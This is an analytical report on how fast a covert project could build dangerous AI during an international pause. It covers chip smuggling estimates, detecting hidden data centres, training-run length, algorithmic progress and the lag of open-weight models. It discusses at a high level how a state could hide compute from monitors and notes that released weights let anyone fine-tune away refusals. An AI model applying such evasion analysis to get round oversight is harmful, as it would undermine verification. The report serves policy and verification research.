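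The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where reporters have found dozens of dealers selling restricted chips. The model multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

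Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Averaging them narrowed the range, so the combined figure may look more certain than the evidence allows. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of it, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It chose a quarter partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of 25% and 33%. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk came to 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it offers only limited support because both estimates drew on the same 2024 model from another think tank.

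The estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing while a powerful government is trying to stop it. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, although only in those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The estimate does not mean that China has a secret data centre containing 660,000 H100-equivalents. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so China could declare them if it joined a pause.

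### What a secret project could obtain

Smugglers sell chips to whoever will pay, but a government preparing to cheat on an agreement could plan ahead and keep the chips together. For a secret Chinese project of this kind, the AI Futures Project estimates an 80% chance of ending up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, assuming the United States carries out its own side of the plan competently.

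The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the percentage range works out to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. Discussions of the scenario mention two different figures, both within this range. The forecasters' median estimate of what a secret project could divert, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the world stock. In one branch of the story, they assume the secret project has 500,000, or 0.25%. The 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* is a round figure near the top of the range, and would be three million H100-equivalents.

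At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, and 1.5 million could do it in under 20. A secret project of either size could therefore match the largest known training run within weeks. The forecasters still expect such a project to advance slowly, because finding better methods takes many experiments as well as one large run. In their scenario, AI research done in the open uses about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the smaller secret project has.

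In *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters say inspectors could locate the other 98.5% of chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, would lead inspectors to the rest. That looks optimistic, given that smugglers may already have moved 3% of the world stock to China. Part of the difference comes from growth in the stock, since the same 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. But smuggling has been growing too, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024. The forecasters' figure therefore depends on governments becoming much better at tracking chips before an agreement begins.

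### Whether a large site can stay hidden

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The chips use about 70 megawatts, at 700 watts each, and servers, cooling and other equipment use the rest. This fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a site uses about twice the rated power of its chips. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power. They think it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines.

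A state could avoid the public grid by generating its own electricity. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so Scher and Thiergart consider substantial secret generation possible. Chips' performance per watt is also rising by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing power that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 32 megawatts in three years.

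Satellite images can also show cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which stand out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

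That conclusion rests on a single open study and on data centres whose owners had no reason to disguise them. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger number would be difficult. Hiding all the smuggled chips in one place would be harder still, because they would rival the largest AI data centre known in mid-2026, which had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power.

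Supply records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

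Even when a chip's buyer is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large sites. Governments could learn more by requiring manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even with classified programmes, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

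People who work on a secret project are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could begin all of these without new technology. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission, but a government may be unable to show other countries what its agents found, which could delay a joint response.

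This evidence makes it unlikely that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips could run for years unnoticed. The odds are much harder to judge for a site with 10,000. MIRI doubts that monitors could reliably find clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which its draft agreement would require registration. Spreading training over many small sites also weakens limits on cluster size, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the draft's definition of a cluster.

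### Why a pause makes slow training worthwhile

An actor with few chips can compensate by training for longer. Normally this makes sense only up to a certain length of time, because someone who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated this limit in *The longest training run* (2022).

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants to do as much training as possible by a deadline T. It buys its chips and starts the run at time S. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total training per dollar is:

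total = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing power a dollar buys at the beginning. Starting later makes the middle term larger and the last term smaller. The total is highest when g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware was improving at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year. At that rate, waiting a month to start training would give access to chips about 2.3% better. A 20-month run would lose 5% of its training time to the wait, so it would be better to start now. A 60-month run would lose only 1.7%, so it would be better to wait. The gain and loss are equal for a run of 43 months, or about 3.6 years.

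Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (hardware rate + algorithm rate + spending rate)

These are continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. The table compares growth close to recent trends with an illustrative pause in which hardware efficiency improves by 6% a year, algorithms improve by 50% and spending grows by 3%.

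| | Recent growth per year | Continuous rate | Growth per year in a pause | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.37 times | 0.315 | 1.06 times | 0.058 |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 1.099 | 1.5 times | 0.405 |
| Spending | 3.5 times | 1.253 | 1.03 times | 0.030 |
| Sum of the rates | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest worthwhile run | 4.5 months | | about 2 years | |

Whether to count spending is debatable. Epoch AI leaves it out of its newer estimate because a developer that can add new chips in the middle of a run does not have to wait for a bigger budget before starting. With hardware improving 1.35 times a year and algorithms three times, it estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. Leaving spending out of the pause example raises the result only from 2.0 years to 2.2. With or without spending, a pause that slows progress makes much longer runs worthwhile.

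A secret project needs fewer chips if its training runs last longer. The next table shows how much training a site could do at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the site | In 4.5 months | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. In two years, it could perform half as much computation as the largest known training run used. A site with 1,000 would be much harder to find, and in the same time could slightly exceed the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Berg and Ho give for training GPT-4. Limits on cluster size that seem safe when runs last a few months may therefore be too loose for a pause that lasts several years.

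During a two-year run, hardware would fail, and mistakes could force engineers to throw away half-finished work. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, while training a language model on 128 groups of chips, could not keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time. A slow run also gives inspectors and informants more time to find the site. MIRI says its 730-day example, which would be far longer than any known training run, might be detected before it finished.

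## Algorithmic progress and the falling cost of a dangerous model

A covert project with few chips can train for longer or wait until the same result takes less computation. AI developers keep finding more efficient ways to reach a given capability, so a small hidden site may be able to train a model in a few years that only a large company can train now, even if the site gets no more chips. A limit on training size therefore allows more capable models every year unless governments lower it or the research behind these savings stops.

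### How researchers measure it

The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, though better data may account for more of it than better algorithms do. Researchers measure it as the fall in the training FLOP needed to reach a fixed capability. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the FLOP, its efficiency gain is three. Multiplying the gain by the FLOP actually used gives the "effective compute", which is how much the old method would have needed:

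effective compute = efficiency gain × training FLOP

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known relationship between a language model's error, its number of weights N and the amount of training data D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each weight and each piece of data count for more every year, at steady rates that can be written g and h. A developer who only wants to match an old model can shrink N and D at those rates. Training FLOP is roughly proportional to N × D, so the requirement falls at the sum of the two:

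FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today × e^(−(g + h)t)

One estimate is that the computing requirement fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, halving roughly every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A critic has calculated that correcting for this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. One of the researchers who made the estimate accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this objection may be devastating.

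### Newer estimates

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two other figures close to threefold a year: a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a finding of about threefold from a study of prices. But the price study measured the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

Estimates that include recent models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and others but later, combines several tests into one capability score. One of its methods sorts models into narrow bands by score, then fits a line to estimate how fast the FLOP needed to enter each band has fallen. The median fall was about tenfold a year, but results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. The researchers considered this method unreliable and preferred another, which gave a sixfold fall a year.

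MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the computing power needed for a capability falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how much the leading models would improve through better methods alone. Catch-up progress may be faster, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on output from the leader's models. It helps a covert project match an existing model, but building something new requires frontier progress.

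To measure catch-up, MIRI tracked which model reached each level of a ten-test index with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. The computing power needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure cannot be a true measure of better methods, because it starts from xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computing power. About a week later, Anthropic released a model at the same level that had probably used far less.

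A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and one other wasteful model were driving the results. Without those two, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The results could still overstate progress, because developers may tune newer models to the tests and test questions can leak into training data. Newer models also do more reasoning while answering, which saves training FLOP but makes them more expensive to use. Even so, the commenter's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall in the FLOP needed for one capability level.

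Direct comparisons between pairs of models also give very different rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training FLOP and did better on tests, which implies algorithmic progress of about 40-fold a year. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same FLOP, and gets only two- to fivefold a year.

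### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is then 100 times too low for anyone to reach it. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time until the capability fits under the limit is:

years = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log(r) = log(100) ÷ log(r)

This takes about 4.2 years at threefold progress and about 11.4 years at 1.5-fold progress, an illustrative rate for a pause that slows research.

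| Source of the rate | Fall in FLOP needed per year | Range given | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative pause | 1.5 times | | 11.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, preferred method | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.0 years |
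| MIRI, best guess for catch-up | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years |

The rows differ by less than the uncertainty within some of them. Under Epoch AI's range, the crossing could come between 14 months and 6.6 years from now. A government could not be confident that the limit would last five years, and would need a way to lower it quickly.

Algorithmic progress will use up some of the margin before an agreement begins. MIRI expects its draft to take effect roughly one or two years after it proposed the limits. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that takes between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

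As training takes less compute, the sites that inspectors need to find also get smaller. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls threefold each year too. Their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years, a single H100 would be above the limit. If this continued for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

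Algorithmic progress can help a covert project more than extra chips would. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can do about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, a quarter of what the capability in the example requires. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold each year, it falls to that level in about 15 months. The project would then still need two years for the training run, or a little over three years in all.

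### Newcomers and the largest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, found that greater efficiency gives more actors access to a given capability and also raises what the largest developers can do. If methods become 100 times as efficient, a group limited to 10²⁴ FLOP can build what used to take 10²⁶, and a company that can afford 10²⁷ FLOP can build what would have taken 10²⁹.

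In an open race, the largest developers would therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and others would gain it later. That gives governments some time to study the danger and prepare defences. Under a pause, law-abiding developers stop using the savings from algorithmic progress to build stronger models, but a covert project can still use those savings to catch up. If the pause begins before any developer has reached the dangerous capability, the covert project could reach it first, and nobody would have the usual warning.

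### Whether progress would continue in a pause

How much progress a pause would stop depends on where the savings come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace them to particular inventions. They worked with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. They swapped modern components for older ones and measured how many more FLOP it took to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly ten years.

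Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gap could come from savings that grow with the size of the training run. When they trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, compared with perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain at 10²² FLOP comes from the move to Transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data.

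If this is right, a small developer gets much less from new methods than a large one. The threshold example would be too pessimistic, because it assumes that methods developed for the largest runs save just as much at 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on training size would also slow discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps a lot at full scale may help little in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. Conversely, Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Without large experiments, a covert project would have trouble telling which ideas were worth using.

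The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the result for 2023 assumes that a trend holds over a range at least ten thousand times wider than anyone tested. The past gains also come largely from the switch to Transformers, which nobody can repeat because every project already has them. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of improving models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Past rates may therefore be a poor guide to how much a project starting from today's methods could gain.

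Better data might keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, even under a cap on training size. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from filtering web text more carefully and training on text written by other models. In an early example, developers used one model to train a smaller one that kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the training cost. Much of this work uses finished models instead of large training runs, so a cap on training size would not stop it.

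A pause could also slow progress by holding down the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86. He also estimates that doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the number of researchers stopped growing, and they never duplicated one another's work, his equations would give:

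efficiency gain after t years = (1 + 0.86t)^1.07

The gain would be 1.9-fold after one year and about fivefold after four, which is close to what 1.5-fold progress a year would give. Progress would then slow, and a hundredfold gain would take about 85 years. But if the exponent were 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range, instead of 1.07, a hundredfold gain would take only six years. His figures also mainly describe the efficiency of running AI, and training efficiency may not improve at the same rate. Progress would probably slow in a pause that froze both experiments and staff, but nobody can say by how much.

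### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues would ban both training above the limit and research that makes general AI systems more capable. They dislike restricting research but see three ways in which allowing it could defeat an agreement. Steady progress would gradually weaken the limits, as in the example. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone was worth a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. And a completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would be useless.

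Enforcing the ban would depend on how few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands can. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP against a list of approved methods, generally those that existed before the agreement. If a run used a newer method, that would probably mean somebody had broken the ban.

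Under MIRI's proposed agreement, training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, and all of Gundlach and colleagues' individual training runs were at least ten thousand times smaller. Inspectors who checked only large runs would therefore miss much useful research. MIRI admits that its thresholds are a gamble. For the upper one, it assumes that nobody can build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, with 10²⁴ FLOP and methods from before the agreement. For the lower one, it assumes that nobody can do so with 10²² FLOP and any methods found through illegal research.

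Some methods could also be public but illegal to use. A researcher in a country outside the agreement might publish one, or the agreement might let scientists publish freely and restrict only what developers train. A covert project could copy each such method from the paper, which would shorten its breakout time. Other countries would not gain a stronger model to respond with, because lawful developers could not use the method. If publication stopped, the covert project would have to make its own discoveries, but outside scientists would also find it harder to check whether permitted systems were safe.

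### How much would reach a covert project

One of the authors of the AI Futures Project's plan, which allows some AI progress during a slowdown, has put numbers on this trade-off. He assumes that half of the progress comes from algorithms and data and half from more training compute. A covert project gets the first half by learning the methods, and the second by stealing the weights of models that others have trained. The share of all progress that reaches the project is therefore:

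share of progress leaked = (0.5 × share of methods leaked) + (0.5 × share of weights leaked)

The author considers three levels of secrecy. Under total research transparency, developers publish all training code and algorithms but protect their weights and some data. Under filtered transparency, selected researchers and auditors work in long-term isolation and share agreed safety information outside. Under algorithmic security, they work in isolation and share almost nothing.

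| Level of secrecy | Methods leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The original table labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the share of algorithmic progress "defended", but this must be a mistake, because the totals only work if these are the shares leaked. For total transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% is 38.5%, which matches the author's 38%. Taking the label literally would give totals of about 22%, 27% and 43%, so the most would leak under the strictest secrecy.

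These percentages are guesses, and their effect depends on how much progress there is to leak. Suppose permitted research and training advance by the equivalent of a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and each percentage applies to the logarithm of that increase. A 38% leak would then give the covert project the equivalent of a 33-fold increase, a 24% leak about ninefold, and a 7% leak less than twofold. Even the strictest regime would leave the project somewhat better off, and it would keep all safety information from the public. The estimates cover only leaks, so the project's own discoveries would add to these gains.

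### When AI does the research

All these crossing times assume a steady rate of progress. The rate could rise if AI systems take over more of the research, as it does in Gan's model.

In the threshold example, if progress holds steady at threefold a year, the FLOP requirement falls tenfold in 25 months and tenfold again in another 25. If progress instead starts at threefold a year and its continuous rate doubles every year, the first tenfold fall takes about 16 months and the second only eight. The capability would then fit under the limit after two years instead of 4.2, and other countries would have the least time to react when the project was closest to finishing.

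Good ideas become harder to find, so faster research does not automatically keep getting faster. Tadepalli works out two conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. First, AI would have to take on new kinds of research task quickly enough that the remaining human work did not hold everything up. Second, the compute needed to run AI would have to fall quickly enough for a fixed number of chips to supply the growing amount of research needed.

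Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort, which has to be above one. The return for new tasks is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this partly on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In those tests, the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of runaway progress. His model also leaves out limits on the chips available for training and experiments, and a pause would restrict those chips.

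An Epoch AI article presents evidence for and against self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, research effort has been more productive than earlier studies assumed, and such acceleration is more likely. But if many of those gains came from larger training runs, research alone achieved less than it seemed to. The article leans towards the view that limited computing power would prevent runaway progress, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in one year.

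Evidence from inside the laboratories is also mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

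The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. The article also links it to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

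Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. The October report is the more useful evidence about breakout time because it describes a measured rate, which had not visibly increased. But it cannot rule out a later acceleration, because most of the speed-up in models like Gan's comes near the end.

A covert project would get less help from automated AI research than a large laboratory would, because it needs chips to run the automated researchers as well as to train models. It could still save time by using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues want a halt before any system can automate AI research, because controlling such a system would require monitoring how people run models as well as how they train them. Such a system would also weaken the research ban, which depends on having few people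 to monitor.

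## Released, stolen and copied models as starting points

Most of the training times above assume that an actor starts from nothing. In practice it would start with the best model it could get, because part of the training would already be done. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a secret site runs 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. Training from scratch would take 19 months. If the project started with a model that had already gone through half of that training, the rest would take nine and a half months. With 90% already done it would take two months, and with the dangerous model itself the project would need no further training.

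Real training doesn't divide this neatly, because the later stages teach different things from the early ones. But developers do build on finished models. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, mainly by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

An actor without a strong model of its own can download one with public weights, steal one with private weights, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

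### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can then copy the model, fine-tune away its refusals and run it unmonitored on private machines.

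Every actor can therefore start from at least the best open-weight model. An agreement to ban new releases would stop this minimum starting point from improving, but could not lower it. Even if governments destroyed every closed model to lengthen breakout time, everyone could still start from the best open-weight one. In early December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November. A ban on releases that began on 3 November would have kept the minimum at a weaker model for as long as the ban held.

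Governments could still make a released model harder to use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, more than twice the 16 at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require registration. But engineers can often store each weight in half a byte with little loss. Ten H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory, could then just hold the model.

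Smaller models are also dangerous in some respects. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights and fits on a standard server with eight H100s. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Limits on chips would therefore restrict how many copies of a released model people could run, and would affect how long they needed a data centre to run it.

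The last chance to control a model comes before its release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot went further and deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Even so, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 in attacks on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

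### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had been released, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model scored 368.

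Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. A group in any country can nevertheless start from at least Kimi's level, because it can download that Chinese model.

Epoch AI does a similar calculation with its own index of general capability, and put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026. Its separate cybersecurity index combines about fifteen tests, according to Ho (2026) in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

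AISI instead looks for the closed model that performs most like a given open-weight model, then compares their release dates. In July 2026 it published results for 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it tested models on fewer networks than tasks.

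| Source and date | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
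| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The five months in the last row is the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 to the release of Kimi's weights.

Raschka's estimate that open-weight developers are three months behind in general and Barry's estimate that they are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity describe different models, because Barry's figure came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did. Open-weight models may well be further behind in cybersecurity, since AISI's newer result for the same Kimi model is also longer than Raschka's. But the difference between the general and cybersecurity lags is probably smaller than the first two figures suggest.

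The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth.

A single release can change the lag of open-weight models by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months for open-weight models that set a new record. The longest was for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. Raschka puts the lag of DeepSeek R1, released the following month, at only 130 days, though on a different index.

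The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, is 148.4 to 159.3 points. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, released eight months earlier, to above that of GPT-5.5, released the same week. Errors in the index probably push many models' scores in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this range implies. Still, a difference of a month or two between measures of the lag may not mean anything.

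### Why a lag is not a breakout time

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release. The model had not changed, so anyone planning to build something dangerous from it had as much work left as before.

A follower may also move quickly because the leader does, as in Gan's model. A three-month lag could therefore mean that the follower does excellent research itself, or that it is good at adopting other people's research. These two kinds of follower would have very different breakout times in a pause.

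Public measures leave out the models that laboratories have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. If a laboratory keeps each model for three months before releasing it, a follower three months behind the public frontier is about six months behind the best existing model. Public comparisons therefore understate both the leader's advantage and what a thief could gain by stealing an unreleased model.

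The lag is most useful when a developer is restricting access to a dangerous capability. It then gives a rough forecast of when the same capability will be available to everyone, and AISI describes it as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. Anthropic used the time this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

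Less than half a year later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model was also strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and did not say that the two models were equally good. But Epoch AI reached a similar view of the danger, finding that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

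Such a forecast can fail. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. Its December tests suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro has now made that jump. For a capability that no developer has reached, such as fully automated AI research, there is no earlier date to count from, so the lag cannot be used to estimate how long the remaining work will take.

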